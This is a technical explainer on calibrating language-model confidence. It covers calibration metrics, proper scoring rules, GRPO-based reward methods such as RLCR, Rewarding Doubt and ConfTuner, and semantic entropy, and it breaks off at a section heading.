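# Semantic-level reward signals for calibrating language model confidence

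## What is calibrated confidence, and how is a model trained by reward?

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), drawing one, and repeating. When asked a question, it nearly always gives an answer, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. People who use language models for medical or legal questions therefore want a measure of how likely each answer is to be right, which is called the model's confidence.

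Developers can improve a model's confidence by reward, which means scoring its answers and adjusting the model toward those that score well. Semantic-level rewards score answers by meaning, so two answers count as the same if they say the same thing in different words. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent method of this kind, called Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR).

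### Calibration and discrimination

A model's confidence is calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the exact values. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a town where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones.

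The table below compares three imaginary models that answer the same ten questions. Each gets the first six right and the last four wrong, so they differ only in their confidence.

| Answers | Outcome | Flat model | Inflated model | Graded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 5–6 | right | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 7 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 8–10 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
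| **ECE** | lower is better | 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| **AUROC** | higher is better | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| **Brier score** | lower is better | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Answers are sorted into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width. Each bin has a gap between its average confidence and its accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. All ten of the flat model's answers fall in one bin, with confidence 0.60 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is zero. The inflated model's answers fall in two bins. Six answers have confidence 0.95 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.05, and four have confidence 0.85 and accuracy 0, a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

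The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The flat model ties on every pair and scores 0.50, the same as random guessing. The inflated model gives the right answer higher confidence in all 24 pairs and scores 1.00. A user who accepted only its answers above 0.90 would see no mistakes, but one who read its 0.85 as a probability would be badly misled. The graded model gives the right answer higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so it scores 17/24, or 0.71.

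A model can therefore have a perfect ECE and a useless AUROC, and the reverse is nearly true too. In practice, models drift toward giving every answer about the same confidence. Yu and colleagues warn about this drift when they compare training methods, and it is the reason to distrust any calibration result reported with ECE alone.

### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The flat model scores (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and the inflated model scores (6 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.85²)/10 = 0.29. The graded model does best, at 0.20, because the Brier score penalizes both the inflated model's overly high confidence and the flat model's lack of spread.

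The score has a further property that makes it useful in training. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model gives it confidence q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

= (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not contain q, and the first is zero only when q equals p. The model therefore gets its best expected score by giving the true probability. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

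Plenty of reasonable-looking scores lack it. Take the plain difference between confidence and outcome, without the square. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected difference is 0.7 − 0.4q, which keeps shrinking as q rises, so the best policy is to claim 100%. A model trained on that score would learn to push every probability to 0 or 1. (The Brier score is a penalty, so when trainers use it as a reward they flip its sign.)

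### Where confidence can be read

Researchers measure a model's confidence in several ways, with no agreed standard. One uses token probabilities, such as the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Generating the answer already produces these probabilities. Another uses stated confidence, a number or a hedge such as "probably" that the model writes next to its answer. A third samples many answers to the same question and measures how far they agree in meaning, as semantic entropy does. Sampling takes more computation, and it needs an equivalence judge, a rule or model that decides which answers mean the same.

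These sources can disagree about the same answers. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They rewarded only right answers, then measured confidence in two ways. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the average token probability of the answer reached 0.72. Both were far too high overall, with ECEs of 0.37 and 0.36 respectively. The token probabilities were thus a real but milder case of the inflated model in the table. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer during its reasoning, so the tokens are close to certain by the time it writes the answer out.

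A stated number or a token probability applies to one answer, while semantic entropy applies to the question, since it describes a whole set of sampled answers. For semantic entropy, Yu and colleagues therefore compute ECE against the share of 16 sampled answers that are right, and for AUROC they count a question as right if at least half of its samples are. For methods with stated confidence, they score a single answer. AUROC values from the two procedures are comparable, but they do not measure quite the same thing.

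### Learning from rollouts

In reinforcement learning, the model receives a training question and produces an answer, usually after some written reasoning. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. A program gives each rollout a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more probable.

For questions with known answers, the standard choice is the correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The check may be an exact string comparison, a program that tests whether two mathematical expressions are equal, or another language model that compares the answer with a reference. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it works very well for improving accuracy. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model with rewards for correct final answers and correct formatting,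 using no human demonstrations of reasoning. The model's average score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The algorithm behind that result is group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict how much reward to expect, so that the trainer can tell a good rollout from an average one. GRPO drops the second model and compares each rollout with its siblings:

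1. Sample a group of rollouts for one question. DeepSeek-R1 used 16, CSR uses 8.
2. Compute the reward r of each rollout.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. The result is the rollout's advantage, A = (r − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Adjust the parameters so that the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Two brakes keep the change small: a cap on how much any one update can gain from shifting a token's probability, and a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

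If two of eight rollouts are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. In this basic version, every token in a rollout has the same advantage, including those in any confidence statement.

Because only differences within the group count, adding the same amount to all eight rewards would change nothing. If all eight rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025), which proposes a variant of GRPO, describes this as a weakness on questions that are much too easy or much too hard. Some trainers also alter the formula. Damani and colleagues, for example, leave out the division by the standard deviation because they say this may help the model learn from examples where its confidence is extremely wrong.

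### Why a correctness reward encourages guessing

Suppose a model has probability p of guessing the right answer to a question. Under the correctness reward, a guess earns p on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. However small p is, guessing never scores lower than abstaining and sometimes scores higher. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state this as a formal result for any grading scheme that awards 1 for right answers and 0 for everything else, and compare it to an exam on which a blank and a mistake both score 0. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's date of birth, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

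Within a GRPO group, this reward can reinforce lucky guesses without discouraging unlucky ones. If seven rollouts abstain on an obscure question and one guesses correctly, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each abstention gets −0.38, so the update makes guessing more likely and abstaining less likely. If the guess is wrong, all eight rewards are zero and the model isn't updated.

Kalai and colleagues aim their argument mainly at evaluation, because developers use scores to choose between models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers only as right or wrong. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong, yet its accuracy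 was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

It is easy to overstate what this argument proves about confidence. The correctness reward favors answering over abstaining, but it is indifferent to the number a model puts beside its answer: a right answer at 55% earns the same as a right answer at 99%. Nothing in the reward pushes stated confidence up. Nothing holds it down either, and the results from Damani and colleagues suggest how that can end. After training on correctness alone, 63% of their model's HotpotQA answers were right, and stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that claimed 100% on every answer would get the same figures. (The reward had never required a stated number, so the experimenters had to append a sentence asking for one.)

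In this experiment, the common claim that correctness training damages calibration held only outside the training task, HotpotQA. On HotpotQA, training reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, closer to the model's confidence, which was already far too high. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

One remedy is to reward abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a right answer or an explicit expression of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training with this reward, the model Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, another factual dataset, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. However, under this rule alone, a model that never answered any question would earn the maximum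 reward.

A more refined remedy is to penalize wrong answers. A right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. A guess that has probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. Answering is therefore better than abstaining above 50% confidence if the penalty is 1, above 75% if it is 3, and above 90% if it is 9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the question so that the test-taker knows the penalty for a mistake.

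Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this as a training reward, drawing a random threshold t for each question and stating it in the prompt. The model refused at nearly the same rate whatever the threshold, and refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty. They had more success when they removed the threshold from the prompt and asked the model to state a confidence q. The trainer then treats the model as abstaining whenever q is below t, rescales the reward so that the penalty stays finite, and averages it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If v is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 2qv − q², which equals v − (q − v)², the correctness reward minus the Brier score of the stated confidence.

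## What do token-level and answer-matching rewards measure?

Researchers use the word "semantic" for different parts of a calibration reward. The designer of a reward has to decide what counts as a right answer, where to read the model's confidence, and which formula to apply to the two. Either or both of the first two decisions can depend on meaning.

Rewards differ in how they determine whether an answer matches the reference. Damani and colleagues used exact string matching when they trained on HotpotQA with their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) accepted any answer that shared enough words with a reference. CSR uses a second language model to decide whether the answer and the reference mean the same thing.

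Methods measure confidence in several ways. RENT, introduced in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the probabilities at every token of the response. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues) uses only the probability of the token that names the chosen option. RLCR and Rewarding Doubt use a number that the model writes. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also uses a written number, but trains on the probabilities of all the numbers the model could have written. CSR uses the agreement among rollouts.

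| Method | What counts as right | Source of confidence | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| RENT | no check | probabilities at every token | negative entropy |
| Amazon's decision-token method | option matches the answer key | probability of the option's token | cross-entropy with a target that depends on correctness |
| ConfTuner | answer matches the reference | probabilities of the tokens for 0 to 100 | expected Brier score |
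| RLCR | exact string match on HotpotQA | stated confidence | correctness minus Brier score |
| Rewarding Doubt | word overlap above a threshold | stated confidence | clipped logarithm |
| CSR | same meaning as the reference | agreement in meaning among rollouts | agreement if right, disagreement if wrong |

The second and third columns vary independently. For example, Damani and colleagues switch to a language model as judge when they evaluate on TriviaQA. This makes the check semantic, but the confidence is still a number in the model's text.

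### Rewarding sharp token probabilities

At each position in a response, the model has a probability p(v) for every token v in its vocabulary. The entropy of those probabilities is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v).

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 (with natural logarithms) when two tokens each have probability 0.5. RENT averages this entropy over all positions in the response and uses the negative of that average as the reward. This reward needs no reference answers, so RENT can train a model on questions nobody has solved.

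RENT does raise accuracy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, Prabhudesai and colleagues used it to raise Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 11.0% to 27.0%. Part of that gain isn't specific to RENT, since a reward for correct formatting alone reached 15.6%, as did random rewards. For most benchmarks, they trained and tested on the same problems, though training didn't use the answers. The exception was GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with separate test questions, where RENT beat the formatting reward for only three of six models.

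Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence and accuracy were correlated, most strongly over the last few tokens of a response, so favoring rollouts with sharper probabilities tends to favor correct answers. But RENT's reward is highest when every token has probability 1, whether or not the answer is right, and a confident wrong rollout receives a higher reward than a hesitant right one. RENT can therefore improve calibration only if accuracy rises faster than confidence.

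### One answer, three wordings

Token probabilities have another drawback, which would remain even if the trainer checked every answer. Suppose a user asks who wrote *Frankenstein*, and the model would name Mary Shelley 90% of the time. It might distribute its probability like this:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Mary Shelley" | 0.45 |
| "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" | 0.25 |
| "It was written by Mary Shelley" | 0.20 |
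| "Percy Shelley" | 0.10 |

The most likely wording has a probability of 0.45, half the total probability the model gives to that person. The model assigns probability one token at a time. If each word is a token, the first word is "Mary" with probability 0.70, "It" with 0.20 and "Percy" with 0.10. After "Mary", the next word is "Shelley" with probability 0.64 and "Wollstonecraft" with 0.36, and 0.70 × 0.64 is 0.45. The 0.64 reflects doubt about whether to include a middle name, not about who wrote the book.

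Suppose that on another question the model spreads the same four probabilities over four different people. Its best guess would have a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.90, but the four sequence probabilities would be the same. An entropy reward also doesn't distinguish between spread over phrasings and spread over answers. A model can earn more of it by concentrating probability on one phrasing of an answer, even if the answer's total probability stays the same.

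### Adjusting the decision token

Multiple-choice questions avoid the split because each option has a one-token label, such as A or B. Yaldiz and colleagues use only tasks of this kind, namely commonsense questions with a few options and content moderation, where the model labels a prompt Safe or Unsafe. They define confidence as the probability the model assigns to the label it outputs after its reasoning.

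To find out why ordinary GRPO leaves this confidence far too high, they first sampled 64 responses per question from three untrained Qwen3 models on two datasets. The label had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and dataset. Reinforcement learning can only favor rollouts that occur, and rollouts with moderate confidence hardly ever did.

Next they replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different label. The model's decision flipped in at least 92% of cases, and the new label again had a probability close to 1. So the label's probability mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to that label and doesn't reflect doubts about the reasoning itself. Damani and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the overconfident answer tokens on HotpotQA.

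The remedy is to train the label separately. GRPO still updates the reasoning tokens, but the label's advantage is set to zero and a cross-entropy loss trains the label instead. The target puts all the probability on the chosen option if the decision is right and divides it equally among the options if it is wrong. With four options, a wrong decision therefore pulls the chosen label's probability toward 0.25. Yaldiz and colleagues did not push it lower because the model might then output a label that contradicts its reasoning.

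This target is biased upward. If the reasoning has settled on one of k options, and that option has probability p of being right, the average target for its label is p + (1 − p)/k. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model assigns the label that average. For a yes-or-no decision with p = 0.6, the best value is 0.8. The loss is therefore not a proper scoring rule, which may account for some of the overconfidence that remains after training.

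The abstract reports an ECE improvement of up to 9 points on a 100-point scale. The largest drop in the results is 8.4 points, from 24.4 to 16.0, for the smallest model on CommonsenseQA. That model's accuracy stayed at 74%, but the middle-sized model's accuracy fell by 2.7 points on the same dataset. Supervised training on the correct labels, without reasoning, lowered the smallest model's ECE to 7.4, but its accuracy was only 69%.

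### ConfTuner: training the number itself

ConfTuner also works on token probabilities, but at the point where the model states its confidence. Li and colleagues prompt the model to answer and then write a percentage. At that position the model has a probability qᵢ for each number i from 0 to 100. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)².

The loss is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its percentage from the probabilities qᵢ. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected Brier score for stating i is (i/100 − p)² + p(1 − p), and the expected loss is the average of these scores weighted by qᵢ. This average is lowest when all the weight is on the smallest score, which belongs to the percentage closest to p. Li and colleagues state this result as a theorem.

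ConfTuner is a fine-tuning loss, not a reward. The trainer computes its gradient directly from the 101 probabilities, without sampling and comparing several confidence statements, so it needs very little compute. Li and colleagues trained on 2,000 questions, with one answer each, in four minutes on four GPUs.

On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.04 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.68 to 0.10 for Ministral-8B. Qwen2.5-7B improved much less, from 0.63 to 0.42. AUROC rose for all three models, with the largest gain for Ministral-8B, from 0.52 to 0.79.

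In another experiment, they trained a Llama model to state confidence in answers written by GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. Averaged over five datasets, Llama's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.10, against 0.16 for GPT-4o's confidence in its own answers. This suggests that stated confidence can be a learned prediction of whether an answer is correct, and that a model other than the one that answered can make it.

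### RLCR: correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues wanted one reward that would improve answers and confidence together. With v equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the stated confidence, the RLCR reward is

R = v − (q − v)².

Wu and colleagues derived the same expression by averaging over abstention thresholds. A right answer receives a reward of 0.99 at 90% confidence and 0.75 at 50%. A wrong answer receives −0.81 at 90%, −0.25 at 50% and 0 at 0%.

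A model can avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence, but Damani and colleagues prove that this is never the best policy if a better answer is available. They show that for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right. Among answers with such calibrated confidence, the one with the highest p earns the most.

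A short proof uses the expected Brier score, (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p)

= p² − (q − p)².

The squared error is zero when q = p, which proves the first part. The remaining term, p², grows with p, which proves the second. An answer with a 60% chance of being right is worth 0.36, one with a 30% chance is worth 0.09, and a deliberate mistake is worth 0. The second part depends on the formula. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can fail with a logarithmic penalty, or with a squared error that outweighs the correctness reward.

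The theorem describes the best possible output, which training may not find. An answer counts as "right" if the checker accepts it, so under exact string matching, p is the probability of matching the reference string. If the reference is "Mary Shelley", then "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" counts as wrong, and a model that maximized the reward would state low confidence whenever it used the longer name.

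### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, with 32 rollouts per question. Each question came with eight paragraphs. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third, so the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The model had to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

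For comparison, they estimated the confidence of their correctness-trained model in several ways. One was to train another 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether an answer was right.

| Training and source of confidence | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | ECE, six other datasets | AUROC, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
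| Correctness reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer tokens | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The headline result compares two trained models, one with an ECE of 0.37 and the other, trained with RLCR, with an ECE of 0.03. The RLCR model was about one point less accurate. It had the best calibration on both HotpotQA and unfamiliar datasets, although its average calibration error of 0.21 on the unfamiliar ones is still large.

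The evidence that RLCR improves discrimination is weaker. On HotpotQA, the answer's token probabilities in the correctness-trained model ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did, and they required no extra computation. RLCR led only on the other six datasets. In a second experiment on mathematics, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier also reached 0.10 and had a higher AUROC (0.78 against RLCR's 0.67).

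Most of the calibration gain comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Having the correctness-trained model write an analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

The size of the gain depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, ECE was 0.09 after RLCR and 0.38 after training on correctness alone. With Qwen3-8B the figures were 0.23 and 0.36.

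An outside test of RLCR on harder mathematics gave mixed results. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with RLCR and with plain GRPO. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, RLCR had the lower ECE, 0.065 against 0.203. On AIME 2024, RLCR did worse on the part of ECE that comes from overconfidence, 0.243 against 0.108. They read the GRPO model's confidence with a probe, a small network attached to its internal state, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rewards. The RLCR model's stated confidence also stayed within a narrow range.

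Wang and colleagues then varied the weight of the squared-error term and found a trade-off between accuracy and calibration. This suggests that the claim of no loss of accuracy is too strong for training, though it doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns a model that has already reached the optimum.

### Rewarding Doubt: a logarithmic penalty

Rewarding Doubt scores stated confidence with a logarithm:

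R = log q if the answer is right,

R = log(1 − q) if it is wrong.

If an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero exactly when q = p. The logarithmic score is therefore proper, like the Brier score, but it penalizes near-certain mistakes much more heavily. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98, while the logarithmic penalty doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The logarithmic penalty would be infinite at 100%, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues clip q, replacing any value below a small constant ε with ε and any value above 1 − ε with 1 − ε.

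This formula does not reward the model for answering correctly. To protect accuracy, Bani-Harouni and colleagues have the model generate its answer first, treat that answer as fixed, and update the model only on the tokens of its confidence statement, a whole number from 0 to 10. When they trained Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%.

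The result only partly carried over to other data. ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but stayed at about 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, although AUROC there improved from 0.54 to 0.64.

On TriviaQA, an answer counted as right if its F1 score against a reference was above 0.5. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. It is more forgiving than exact matching, but it still compares strings. Against the reference "Mary Shelley", the answer "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" scores 0.8 and passes. "It was written by Mary Shelley" and the incorrect answer "Percy Shelley" both score exactly 0.5 and fail.

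### Is stated confidence stable?

The main criticism of stated confidence is that it varies even when the answer stays the same. Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with RLCR and looked for this variation in three ways.

The paper first examines one answer at the token where the confidence number begins and finds that several other numbers had substantial probability. It then samples eight responses to one question, three of which give the same correct answer, "Take It Easy", with different confidences. Finally, it samples eight responses to each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions, uses a language model to group them by meaning, and computes the standard deviation of stated confidence within each group. It reports that confidence varied widely within groups and did not track how many of the responses agreed. The paper plots the size of this variation but doesn't give a number for it in the text.

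Damani and colleagues do not discuss CSR, but they make a claim relevant to the criticism in their introduction, where they write that RLCR reduces the variance of confidence across reasoning chains that lead to the same answer. However, their supporting plot shows only RLCR, not the correctness-trained model, and they again give no numbers in the text. For each answer, they kept the reasoning fixed, sampled several analyses of it, and found that the standard deviation of confidence was low in most cases. When they also resampled the reasoning, confidence varied noticeably more, but those samples could contain different answers.

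Yu and colleagues let the reasoning vary and held the meaning of the answer constant, while Damani and colleagues either held both constant or let both vary. Both findings could easily be true, because an RLCR model may state consistent confidence for one piece of reasoning but different confidence when it reaches the same answer through other reasoning. Neither experiment includes a model without RLCR, so neither shows whether RLCR made stated confidence more or less stable.

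Such a comparison would still need careful interpretation, because a model that always states about the same confidence is stable by default. The correctness-trained model stated between 90% and 100% confidence for nearly all its HotpotQA answers.

Damani and colleagues compare the two models on a related kind of consistency. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to its different answers should add up to no more than 1. On HotpotQA, RLCR's totals clustered around 1. On other datasets, both models' totals exceeded 1, but RLCR's were closer to it.

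Responses that give the same answer to the same question are all right or all wrong, provided the checker compares meaning. Their average Brier score therefore equals the squared error of their average confidence plus the variance of their confidences. Instability with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the score, and a standard deviation of 0.2 adds 0.04. RLCR's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, so moderate variation would explain only a small part of its error. Damani and colleagues also found that averaging the confidence from several analyses of one answer improved the Brier score only modestly, which fits this estimate. But the same variation could determine whether a user acts, if they see a single number and act only when it is above 80%.

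The other half of the complaint is that stated confidence fails to track agreement among responses. This is harder to count as a fault, because agreement is itself only an estimate of correctness. On TriviaQA, Bani-Harouni and colleagues found that agreement among an untrained model's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.59 for the model's stated confidence. After training, stated confidence reached 0.86, so it ranked answers better than it would have by copying the untrained model's agreement.

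## How can confidence be read from the meanings of sampled answers?

The agreement score that did so well on TriviaQA needs only several answers to the same question, with no training or stated confidence. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced semantic entropy, the best-known score of this kind. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested it on more models and simplified it for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

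### Semantic entropy

In its simplified form, the calculation has four steps:

1. Sample K answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used 10, and Yu and colleagues use 16.
2. Sort the answers into semantic clusters. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins the first cluster whose founding member means the same, according to the equivalence judge, or else starts a new one.
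3. Compute each cluster's share P(c), the number of answers in it divided by K.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, SE = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

The original version differs in step 3, where Kuhn and colleagues added up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues found that just counting the answers in each cluster works about as well.

In the *Frankenstein* example, the entropy over the four wordings is 1.26. Merging the three wordings that name Mary Shelley leaves two meanings, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the entropy drops to 0.33. If the four answers named four different people, nothing would merge and the entropy would stay at 1.26. Semantic entropy therefore distinguishes the two cases, which the sequence probabilities could not do.

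Kuhn and colleagues tested the idea on OPT, an open model with 30 billion parameters, sampling ten answers per TriviaQA question. The answers formed 1.9 clusters on average when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it answered incorrectly. Counting clusters had an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy had 0.83. On CoQA, where the model reads a passage before answering, the difference was larger, with 0.66 for counting clusters and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

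Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models and five datasets. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the entropy, plus one answer with little randomness, which they marked right or wrong. Semantic entropy predicted whether that answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over wordings and a classifier trained on the model's internal state each reached 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true reached 0.70.

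### From entropy to confidence

Semantic entropy (SE) rises with doubt and can exceed 1, so it can't be used directly as a confidence. Yu and colleagues convert it with exp(−SE). If a model's answers divide equally among M meanings, the entropy is log M and the confidence is 1/M. When the shares are unequal, the confidence is one over the effective number of meanings, exp(SE), which is the number of equally common meanings that would have the same entropy.

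One of their examples asks how many seasons of *The Smurfs* there are. The reference answer is nine. An untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave that answer in 15 of 16 samples. The other sample invented a second series, also with nine seasons, and formed its own cluster. The entropy is

−(15/16) log(15/16) − (1/16) log(1/16) = 0.234,

and exp(−0.234) is 0.792, or one over 1.26 effective meanings. The model's accuracy on this question was 15/16, or 0.938. The score is 0.15 lower, even though the only disagreement came from the one wrong answer.

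The largest cluster's share, by contrast, is exactly 0.938. It estimates the probability that the model gives its most common answer. The score exp(−SE) is a geometric mean of all the shares, with each share weighted by itself, so it can never exceed the largest one. The table shows how much the two measures can differ.

| How 16 answers divide | Largest share | Entropy | exp(−entropy) |
|---|---|---|---|
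| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 15, 1 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| 10, 3, 2, 1 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 8, 8 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 8 and eight single answers | 0.50 | 1.73 | 0.18 |
| sixteen single answers | 0.06 | 2.77 | 0.06 |

In the fourth and fifth rows, the most common answer has the same share, but the score falls from 0.50 to 0.18 because the remaining answers are more scattered. That scatter may help rank questions by difficulty, but it does not directly measure how often the most common answer is right.

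The lower score is sometimes closer to the truth. In the third row, the question was who said "one man's vulgarity is another's lyric". The answer is Justice Harlan, but the untrained Llama named George Carlin ten times, Oscar Wilde three times, H. L. Mencken twice and Lawrence J. Peter once. All sixteen answers were wrong, so a confidence of 0.35 was less misleading than 0.63.

The difference affects reported calibration. Suppose a model divides its answers 90 to 10 between two meanings on many questions, and the larger cluster is right on 90% of them and the smaller cluster on the other 10%. On average, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of its samples are right, which is the accuracy Yu and colleagues use for ECE. Its exp(−SE) is 0.72, so its ECE is 0.10 even though its shares are perfectly calibrated. For an overconfident model, the same downward bias offsets part of the overconfidence, so ECE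 understates the error.

### Scoring each answer separately

Semantic entropy gives the same confidence to the fifteen right answers about *The Smurfs* and the wrong one, because it assigns one score to the whole question. Semantic Density, which Xin Qiu and Risto Miikkulainen introduced in 2024, scores each answer by how much probability the model assigns to answers close to it in meaning.

Yu and colleagues use a version based on clusters. They weight each distinct sampled wording by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers aren't penalized for their length. An answer's score is the weight of the wordings in its cluster divided by the total weight of all the wordings. If all four *Frankenstein* wordings are sampled and each word is one token, the weights are 0.67, 0.63 and 0.76 for the three that name Mary Shelley and 0.32 for "Percy Shelley". Any answer naming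 Mary then scores 0.87, and the answer naming Percy scores 0.13. The original method uses graded similarity instead of clusters, so a near-synonym can count partially.

On three untrained models, this version of Semantic Density had an average AUROC within 0.004 of semantic entropy's. However, Yu and colleagues averaged the scores of all 16 answers to each question, so their comparison doesn't test whether scoring answers separately lets Semantic Density tell wrong answers from right ones to the same question.

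### Are meanings calibrated before any training for it?

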